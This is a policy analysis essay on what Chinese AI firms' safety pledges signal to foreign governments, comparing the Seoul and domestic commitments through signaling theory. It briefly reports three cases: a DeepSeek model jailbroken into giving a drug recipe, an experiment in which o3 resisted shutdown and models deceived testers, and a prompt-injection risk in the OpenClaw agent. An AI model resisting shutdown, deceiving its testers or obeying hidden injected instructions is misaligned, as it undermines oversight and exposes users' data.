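# Chinese AI Developers' Safety Commitments as Signals to Foreign Governments

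## Why a company's safety promise can matter to a foreign government

Since 2024, some Chinese AI companies have signed public pledges to test their most capable models for severe dangers and to be open about what they find. One is the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, commonly called the Seoul Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Another is the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 at the invitation of China's AI industry alliance. Both are voluntary and concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Foreign governments and analysts disagree about what, if anything, they can learn from the signatures.

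Four companies come up again and again in that disagreement:

- Zhipu AI is a start-up that sells language models to businesses, and it was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit.
- DeepSeek is a start-up that became famous abroad in January 2025, when it released one of the world's best open-source models.
- Alibaba is the e-commerce and cloud computing group behind the Qwen family of models.
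- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that builds language and video models.

### What a government cannot see

An AI model trained in China can cause harm in other countries. The risk is especially clear with open-source releases, because anyone can download, alter and run the model, and the developer can't recall it. Singer (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that a Chinese model could soon be powerful enough to cause harm worldwide. He gave the example of an earlier DeepSeek model that users could easily jailbreak (prompt to ignore its safeguards) and that reportedly gave one of them a recipe for methamphetamine. Police can deal with a drug recipe, but the same weakness in a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would concern every government.

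A foreign government would like to know what is happening inside a Chinese AI laboratory, but it mostly can't find out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure its rivals about American AI, and the difficulty is the same in both directions. An outsider would have to confirm that the models it knows about lack dangerous abilities or inclinations, and that there are no models it doesn't know about. The tools for checking known models are immature, and developers have secrets to protect. Ruling out unknown models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to detect hidden data centres.

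A government can see another country's AI model and still not know what its owner intends to do with it. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, which makes it hard to tell why another state is developing them. Governments then rely on assumptions. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers discussed Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten human champions at the board game Go. The researchers treated the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American official can easily make the same assumption about Zhipu and the Chinese state.

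### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is an act by which one party lets another infer something it cannot observe directly, such as an intention. The economics of signaling comes largely from Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), Spence showed when well-informed people can convey information to poorly informed ones by taking a costly action. His main example was education as a signal to employers.

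*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) also uses hiring as an example, to show when a costly action is unnecessary. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and does not know whether the applicant, Sally, is able. Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if she is able and miserable in the demanding one if she isn't. Then the employer can just ask her, because she has no reason to tell a lie that would put her in a job she would dislike.

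If the demanding job instead pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, Sally will want it whatever her ability. She will claim to be able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. The employer has to look for something that an applicant of low ability would struggle to produce, such as a hard degree.

Sally's claim is cheap talk, a statement that costs the same whether or not it is sincere and so proves little by itself. The degree is a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would find too expensive or too risky to copy. The total cost of an act can mislead, because the signal depends on the difference between what the act costs a sincere party and what it costs an insincere one. Let *g* be the gain from being believed, *s* the cost to a sincere party and *i* the cost to an insincere one. The act separates the two when *s* < *g* < *i*.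 Suppose foreign trust is worth $50 million in sales to an AI company, which can earn that trust by agreeing to two months of outside testing before every release. A company that already tests thoroughly might lose $5 million by agreeing, while one that cuts corners might lose $80 million in delays and repairs. Only the careful company agrees. If the requirement were instead a flat fee of $20 million, both companies would pay it, and foreign governments could not use the payment to tell them apart.

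A safety pledge alone is probably weak evidence that a company is careful, because any company that wants foreign customers would like foreign governments to believe it is careful, whether or not it is.

That comparison is a little too harsh, because an AI company whose model caused a disaster would suffer too, so its interests partly overlap with those of a worried foreign government. Farrell and Rabin also describe an applicant in a similar position, who wants to exaggerate only somewhat because she doesn't want to talk herself into a job she can't handle. Her words still carry some vague information, and they can be more exact the closer her interests are to the employer's. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) reaches a compatible result for states. In its model of crisis bargaining, an adversary's statements can change what the other side believes about its intentions, even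 when they are easy to make.

Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality. If a government disregards every pledge, companies have no reason to put anything meaningful into one, so the government is right to disregard them. Real listeners usually start instead from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

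### Half a million soldiers

Arms control provides an example of a very costly signal that did not remove doubts. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A state planning an attack would be unlikely to want to give up that much of its army. Kydd (2000) developed a theory of reassurance and applied it to Gorbachev's strategy. Its central result is that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

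The West was slow to be reassured. A week later, a British minister told Parliament that the cuts were welcome but would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and artillery from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard (1988)). According to the editors who published the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, some officials in the incoming Bush administration believed that Gorbachev was scheming to split NATO by winning over the West European public. Declassified cables released by the National Security Archive (2018) show senior Italian officials complaining that the public would stop supporting defence budgets if it felt less threatened.

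These worries were reasonable, because a sender can give up a lot to send a signal and still be dangerous, and even a sincere signal can serve as propaganda.

### Paying now, or making it painful to back down

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) is the standard account of how states make signals costly. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front on something like a troop mobilisation. The money is gone whatever happens next, so the willingness to spend it is evidence of the leader's resolve. A leader can also tie hands by making a public commitment that harms the leader only if it is broken. Fearon calls this harm an audience cost because a domestic political audience inflicts it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though doing so raises the risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning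 that rules out bluffing does not always seem to work in real cases.

For an AI company, sinking costs would mean spending on safety before anyone forces it to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of large investments in facilities for testing models. Giving up revenue also counts. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic published a 244-page document on its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, giving access only to selected partners. Anthropic lost sales, but the decision was also very good advertising, so the net cost was smaller than it looked, and a careless company might have been tempted to do the same.

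Tying hands would mean making a public promise specific enough that outsiders could catch the company breaking it. CSET lists public commitments to test and evaluate models under this heading. If the Chinese pledges fit any category, they fit this one. But such a promise works only if someone can detect a breach and someone will punish it, and an American case shows how unreliable that can be. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an advocacy group, cites press reporting that Google broke a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new models. CDT adds that the temptation to break a promise grows as models improve, because delaying a launch to keep it costs more when the model will bring in more revenue.

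Patell and Guest identify a similar problem between states. If the prize is big enough, an aggressive state will do whatever it takes to reassure others, wait until it has the prize, and then do as it likes. They add that intentions change over time, as do the people in charge. A commitment signed in 2024 is therefore evidence about the company's management at that time, which may have changed since.

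*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested in a series of experiments how a signal's cost affects its credibility. It added two types of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands: installment costs, which the sender is committed to paying in the future, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were small. These results may not carry over to AI, because Quek tested the kind of signals that states send each other. If they do, adding a small cost to an ordinary pledge would achieve almost nothing, but a deposit that a company got back once outside testers had confirmed its claims might achieve more.

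### Whose intentions?

All of this assumes one sender, but a Chinese company's pledge may have two: the company and the Chinese state. The pledge could reveal whether a company such as Zhipu or DeepSeek really intends to run the tests and hold back a model that fails them. It could reveal what the state wants from its companies, or only what the state wants others to believe.

Companies and their governments sometimes want different things, as CSET notes in general terms. The United States provided a public example in June 2026, when a national security directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

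The evidence for the second possibility is who organised the domestic pledge. The industry alliance behind it takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work formed the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On that view, the pledge is an early outline of policy and offers little evidence about any one signatory.

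The alliance issued its pledge in English as well as Chinese, so someone meant it for foreign readers too. This is weak evidence that the pledge is insincere, since a sincere sender would also want foreigners to know about it.

What the company and the state do after a pledge is more informative than the pledge itself. A company delaying a lucrative release because of a failed test is evidence about the company, while regulators turning the pledge into enforceable rules is evidence about the state. If neither happens and officials keep praising the pledge at conferences abroad, the case for image-making gets stronger. More than one of these explanations can be true, and a foreign official who treats evidence for one as evidence for another will misread the pledge.

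### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. In English, safety usually means that something does no accidental harm, while security means protection against an enemy. Chinese readers work out the sense from the surrounding words, but "artificial intelligence" doesn't make it clear. The sentence 企业应保障人工智能安全 can be correctly translated as either "companies should ensure AI safety" or "companies should ensure AI security". The December 2024 pledge has this ambiguity in its title. Singer translates it as "Safety Commitments", but the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, points out that the pledge's own English version uses "AI safety and security". The enemy can also be political. A 2025 Chinese standard lists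 31 *anquan* risks that AI developers must guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

### Timeline

Singer and the China Media Project document most of the events up to 2025, and the University of Maryland and Chatham House document those of 2026.

- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI summit, two weeks after launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative.
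- May 2024: The UK and South Korea announce the Seoul Commitments.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them, sign the domestic pledge.
- January 2025: DeepSeek's new open-source model draws worldwide attention.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the AI Action Summit.
- March 2025: China's internet regulator publishes the standard with the 31 risks.
- July 2025: China announces a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, where the industry alliance also releases an expanded, seven-point version of its pledge.
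- November 2025: The standard takes effect.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release.
- June 2026: An American executive order asks companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI limits the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request.

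## What the Chinese companies promised, in Seoul and at home

The Seoul Commitments came out on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, with 16 signatories. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others.

### Zhipu signs alone

The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign, and Singer reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much the pledge needed support from the world's second AI power. He thinks the companies that didn't sign were not necessarily uninterested, but he doesn't explain why they didn't. They may have found the duties too strict or been waiting to learn Beijing's position.

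Zhipu was a fairly prominent signatory. It ranked third in market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, and according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, its backers included Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent signed.

The summary of the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) singled out companies from China and the United Arab Emirates as having agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, contributed a statement about aligning AI systems with human values but did not mention risk limits or stopping development or deployment. Several of the American executives quoted in the release were just as vague, so little can be inferred from his omission.

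On the last day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that China was not one of them. A Chinese company probably wouldn't have signed a foreign text against Beijing's wishes, but a government can permit something without endorsing it, so Zhipu's signature is better evidence about the company than about the Chinese state.

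The UK government added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. 01.AI is an open-source model start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft. In June 2026 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page still showed 7 February 2025 as the date of its latest update. The four additions bring the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

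MiniMax and 01.AI joined strangely late, three days before the next summit, in Paris, by which time all signatories had promised to publish a safety framework. Either the two companies had a document nearly ready or nobody expected them to meet the deadline. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, still listed all three Chinese signatories among the companies without one.

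### What a Seoul signatory has to do

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, sets out the full duties. Each company promised to publish a framework for dealing with severe risks, centred on a set of risk thresholds. A threshold is a level of risk that the company considers intolerable unless the risk is reduced. The company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must also say which safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway.

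Suppose a company decides that its models must never enable someone with an undergraduate degree in biology to make a dangerous virus. Before releasing a new model, it runs tests and finds that the model gives such people a lot of useful help. The company trains the model to refuse those requests, adds a filter and repeats the tests. If the remaining risk is below the threshold, the company can release the model. If no safeguard reduces the risk that far, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

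This promise to stop is the most demanding part of the text. A company that kept it would lose the money it had spent on the model and the sales. The promise covers development as well as release, which is sensible because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

A company could still avoid this commitment in several ways. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and it can change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. The duty to publish matters because it would at least let outsiders read the threshold and object. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company a few months behind the leaders could argue in good faith that they don't cover its models.

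The pledge also lets companies keep sensitive details out of their public reports, but they should still share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Home governments can also advise on where the thresholds should be. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. British officials therefore have no particular claim to information that Zhipu doesn't publish, even though Britain organised the pledge.

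### Seventeen companies sign at home

Seven months after Seoul, on 24 December 2024, the 17 companies signed the domestic pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, called it the strongest collective position on the subject by Chinese industry so far. The signatories were a varied group:

- Language-model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
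- Large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.
- Older AI and software companies: Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and 360 Security.
- State-owned telecoms: China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

One widely used English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) text translates the registered company names literally, so readers who search it for DeepSeek may wrongly conclude that the company never signed. The copy lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Moonshot, a start-up that Singer mentions alongside DeepSeek for the quality of its reasoning models, was in fact absent from the first group of signatories. The number of signatories had grown to 22 by January 2026.

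Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only Chinese companies that have made both the Seoul and the domestic promises. The other 14 original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, have made only the six domestic promises that follow.

1. **Organisation.** Each company names a leader for AI safety and security, sets up a specialist team and manages risks from development through to deployment. It sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate safety measures when it releases open-source models.
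2. **Testing.** Specialists red-team each model before its release or update, which means that they attack it to find weaknesses. For large models, they concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data.** The company looks for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in the training data. It encrypts operational data and controls who can see trade secrets and users' private information.
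4. **Infrastructure.** The company monitors the hardware and software that run its AI systems, stages mock break-ins and prepares an emergency plan.
5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety measures and tells the public what its models can do, where they are useful, what their limits are and what risks they carry.
6. **Research.** The company studies the risks of new applications such as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and AI-controlled robots. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". It shares its findings with the public.

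Much of this is ordinary good practice for a software company, and the data and infrastructure promises would suit a bank nearly as well as an AI laboratory. The chosen test domains of healthcare, finance and law are where Chinese businesses want to use language models, and a hospital needs to know that the model it buys gives reliable answers. These tests won't show whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. Signatories are free to run weapons tests too, but they haven't specifically promised to.

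### Who wrote the December text

In the preamble, the signatories describe their pledge as industry self-regulation, but the industry did not draft it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on AI safety governance, reports that the institute researched and drafted the text and issued it through the AIIA.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the alliance launched in 2017 with most of China's top technology firms and universities as members. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA. CAICT wrote a pledge, and the AIIA collected the signatures.

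The alliance had made an earlier attempt in May 2019, when it published a draft pledge on self-discipline for the AI industry and gave its members and the public a month to comment. The draft already contained the phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which New America translates as "secure/safe and controllable".

Governments organised the Seoul Commitments as well as the December pledge, but Britain and South Korea had no authority over Zhipu, which could have ignored them with little consequence. A Chinese company that turns down its own industry ministry's research institute has to consider how that will affect its next dealings with the ministry. A company's signature on the December pledge could be sincere, but a company that only wanted to stay on good terms with the ministry would probably sign too.

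### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | December 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Deadline | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | None |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds of intolerable risk and illustrate them with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | Outline measures to reduce risks, with no promise to stop |
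| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, plus reliability tests in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | Take "appropriate" safety measures |
| Data | No specific duty | Detect data poisoning, encrypt operational data and control access |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Monitor systems, stage mock break-ins and prepare for emergencies |
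| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a leader and set up a specialist team |
| Public information | Report capabilities, limitations and progress on the commitments | Report capabilities, limitations, risks and safety measures |
| Role of outsiders | Reward people who report flaws and explain how outsiders help to assess risks | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" |
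| Role of governments | Take advice on thresholds and share sensitive details with the home government | No mention |
| AI-generated content | Help users recognise it | No specific duty |
| Research | Prioritise risks to society | Study new applications such as agents and robots |

The Chinese text resembles the Seoul commitments so closely that Singer believes Seoul directly inspired it. Signatories of both even promise to use AI on the world's or society's greatest challenges. Singer sees a familiar pattern, in which China starts a domestic project with its own vocabulary before moving towards an international one, so that officials can trace the idea to Chinese roots.

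The December pledge is broader than the Seoul text. It applies to every AI model, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that its models are slightly behind the best. It also covers open-source releases, which the Seoul text leaves out. That matters a great deal because the signatories include DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the pledge's word "appropriate" could mean anything from months of testing to a warning on the download page.

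The largest difference is the missing promise to stop, and "baselines" do not replace it. In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard that every system must meet, so a company can have excellent baselines without deciding what would make it cancel a model.

The drafters knew about risk thresholds. After the signing, CAICT asked the companies to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, the request referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both link what a company may do with a model to how dangerous the model is. In its blue book, CAICT says OpenAI's policy allows a model to be deployed only if its risk is medium or lower, and it advises Chinese companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept.

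Singer suggests that they left the promise out because red lines could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had frightened investors and founders. The number of signatories may be another reason. China Mobile and 360 Security have little use for a rule about cancelling extremely dangerous models, and an organiser who wants 17 signatures will look for wording that all 17 can accept.

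The looser wording makes it harder for outsiders to catch a company breaking its pledge, though neither explanation implies that the signatories are reckless. Under the Seoul text, anyone could see whether Zhipu published a framework by February 2025. Under the December text, a foreign government could notice that a company had published no information about a model's limits, but it would struggle to show that a baseline was unrealistic or a safety measure inappropriate.

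CAICT's blue book also summarises the Seoul Commitments, in one sentence, as a promise to complete specified tests before release. It doesn't mention thresholds or stopping. A one-sentence summary has to leave something out, but this one makes the commitments look much more like the pledge that CAICT wrote itself.

### The July 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui led the release of a revised version with seven commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, took part in the meeting where the framework was released.

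The first five commitments barely changed. The new seventh commitment is about international cooperation, and a company could meet most of it by sending staff to conferences. It calls for taking part in global discussions of AI safety and sharing experience of identifying and controlling risks. It also covers public education and training, to narrow the gap between countries and people that benefit from AI and those that don't.

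The sixth commitment, on research, changed the most. In December, the companies promised to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. In the new version, they instead promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

For a foreign government, the July text is both a gain and a loss. It refers to misuse, one of security officials' main worries, which the December text did not mention in those terms. It does not specify which scenarios are high-risk, so a reader has to guess whether biological weapons count. The Seoul text doesn't name any weapons either, but it requires each company to give concrete examples in its own framework. The July text also has no equivalent of "uncontrollable elements," the closest the December text came to the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

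CAICT still seemed concerned about loss of control after the deletion. Six months later, its blue book described an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 out of 100 tests, and discussed models that deceive the people testing them. The deletion may have happened because officials moved the subject elsewhere, or because an editor wanted a shorter paragraph. Even in December, the companies had only promised to research "uncontrollable elements" and had not said what they would do if they found any.

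The July text also differs, less obviously, in who makes the promises. The December text came with a list of companies. In July, the members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" the commitments, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. A member such as Peking University can't commit Alibaba to testing its models. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the new version into practice through disclosure and testing, but it published the text without a list of them. Its later count of 22 signatories is for the December text. A foreign official should therefore be careful about saying that DeepSeek, for example, has promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios.

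### Trust at home and trust abroad

The Chinese and English versions of the July text give different reasons for the pledge. In the English preamble, commitments to self-discipline are essential for gaining "the trust of the international community", while in the Chinese they are essential for *shehui xinren* (社会信任), or social or public trust. The next sentence differs in a similar way. The signatories accept supervision by "all sectors of society" (社会各界) in the Chinese version and oversight by "all stakeholders" in the English.

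The difference in wording is some evidence that the pledge is public relations for foreigners, but not proof. *Shehui* does not exclude people outside China, and a translator who knew that foreigners would be reading might have made the phrase more specific without being told to. The duties are nearly the same in both languages.

The December English version has an almost identical phrase, "the trust of the global community", so the appeal to foreigners predates the July revision. The Chinese wording in December was probably also "social trust", judging by how little the rest of the preamble changed between the two English versions.

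A pledge that wins trust abroad can also bring prestige in China as a result. In the Chinese announcement that accompanied the July text, CAICT said that international colleagues at the conference had highly praised China's work on voluntary safety commitments.

In two other places, the pledge looks better in Chinese than in English. The Chinese phrase for "realistic" baselines (符合实际需求) means that the baselines should fit actual needs, while the English word sounds like an excuse for low standards. In the third commitment, the Chinese version of "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" is clearly about models leaking trade secrets, private information and files that users have uploaded, but the English could easily remind a Western reader of censorship.

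### A separate pledge on agents

The July text no longer mentioned agents, but in early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate agent-safety commitments under the AIIA's leadership, according to a later issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can open files, send messages or install software.

The companies signed just before the subject became urgent in China. OpenClaw, an agent, was spreading quickly there, and on 5 February MIIT's vulnerability database warned about security risks in some versions. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the agent. The AIIA began testing the security of cloud companies that host OpenClaw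 and collecting examples of good practice from them.

The newsletter gives the number of companies but not their specific duties, so it is hard to tell whether they promised more about agents than the 17 companies did in December 2024. The AIIA deserves slight credit for its timing, because it organised a pledge on the problem before the government's public warnings became frequent.

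## The view that the commitments show real agreement on AI risk

Singer welcomed the December pledge. When he wrote about it on 28 January 2025, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about advanced AI beyond a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But 16 Chinese companies that had not signed the Seoul pledge had now made much the same promises, sometimes in identical words. Singer calculated that most of the companies building powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges, which he called a surprising consensus.

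Singer's argument holds even if some companies signed insincerely. The drafters at CAICT evidently knew the Seoul text and borrowed many of its remedies. They could have ignored it if they thought Western fears about AI were a fantasy or a pretext for holding China back. An American engineer and a Chinese engineer who both have to red-team a model and describe its limits have something practical to discuss, even when their governments are barely speaking. Singer called such promises "temporary scaffolding" for companies to use until governments built something permanent, and he did not think they could replace regulation.

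His main reservation is about red lines, which he considers the central part of the Seoul text and which the Chinese drafters left out. If they did so for economic reasons, as he suggests, they may have no objection to red lines in principle. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives this some support, describing Chinese AI policy since 2017 as cycling between growth and control depending on how China sees its own technology and economy. The drafters could then add red lines once Beijing felt more secure. The July 2025 revision is weak evidence against this, because it still included none, six months after DeepSeek's success had given Beijing a reason to feel secure.

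### A Chinese version first

The 16 companies could have signed the Seoul Commitments. Singer attributes their separate route to China's habit of starting with a version of its own. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi introduced in October 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, dates the initiative to 20 October, 12 days before the Bletchley summit opened. Singer adds that China treats the initiative as complementary to Bletchley, which it often praises.

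Twelve days is very little time to publish a statement and then decide whether to join a foreign one, so Beijing had probably already decided about Bletchley. The example therefore shows how China presents a decision to join, but it is weaker evidence that a Chinese text leads to one. The initiative also dealt with international governance from the start, so it was hardly a domestic trial like the December pledge.

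In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who works with Singer at Carnegie, describes a longer sequence that fits the pattern better. In September 2021, an expert committee at China's science ministry issued ethical norms that called for AI always to stay under human control. Two years later, Xi's initiative repeated the idea with the authority of the top leadership, and a few weeks after that China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. But Sheehan also attributes the signing to Chinese officials' worry about being shut out of international rule-making. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, which makes signing it "cheap talk" in signaling theory.

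### The forecast for Paris

Based on this pattern, Singer wrote that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. If they also published safety frameworks alongside Western companies, he expected industry-led commitments to gain new energy.

Part of this prediction came true within ten days, when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments. MLex called this a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies. Both had signed the December pledge in China first, as the pattern would suggest. But they were only 2 of the 16 companies that had signed the pledge in China and not the Seoul commitments, and no others had followed by June 2026.

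The part about frameworks failed, since none of the Chinese signatories had published one by the end of 2025. Joining late does little to excuse MiniMax and 01.AI, because Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day as they did, and both are among the 12 companies whose frameworks METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

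Another explanation, that the domestic pledge is a substitute for the international one, fits these results at least as well as Singer's. A company that can show foreign customers a Chinese pledge, already translated into English, has less reason to accept the stricter duties of the Seoul text. Singer could still be right, since the idea of human control took about two years to get from the science ministry's committee to Bletchley. But the December pledge was already 18 months old in June 2026.

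### What the party means by *anquan*

Sheehan offers evidence that Chinese officials no longer mean only censorship and political stability when they write about AI *anquan*. If they meant only that, the resemblance to Seoul would prove little. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he said that the party had mostly used the word for ideology, political stability and online content, but that over the previous year it had begun to use "AI safety" in a sense closer to the Western one, which includes potential catastrophes.

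Sheehan's main evidence is a single clause from the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy every five years. In July 2024 the leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. The clause is in the section on national security, where it directly follows cybersecurity in a subsection on public security that also covers food and drug safety, the monitoring of biological dangers, and disaster relief. Because the leaders covered AI-generated content briefly in a separate section, Sheehan is confident that they did not have censorship in mind here.

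The documents that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but no risk that a Western AI safety researcher would call extreme. An article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, came closer by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed. When Colville asked what the party's top leaders understand about AI, he said that we don't really know.

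Sheehan has much better evidence about Chinese scientists. Wen Gao is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans, and warned that the result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Hinton and Bengio in 2023 in urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan says scientists like these often have more influence on policy in China than their American counterparts, while Chinese business leaders have less. These scientists don't all agree. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

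Sheehan also reports that in March 2024, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a joint statement in Beijing with Chinese and Western scientists, recommending red lines that frontier AI development should not cross. Zhang's public statement in Seoul two months later did not mention any red lines, but he clearly knew of the idea and had been willing to endorse it. This makes Zhipu's signature in Seoul somewhat more believable, but it also makes it harder to understand why the company then published no thresholds.

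This evidence is mostly about professors and party documents, though Zhang is an exception. Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies, unlike American ones, had published relatively little safety research. A wider official meaning of *anquan* gives companies a reason to care about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba cares about it.

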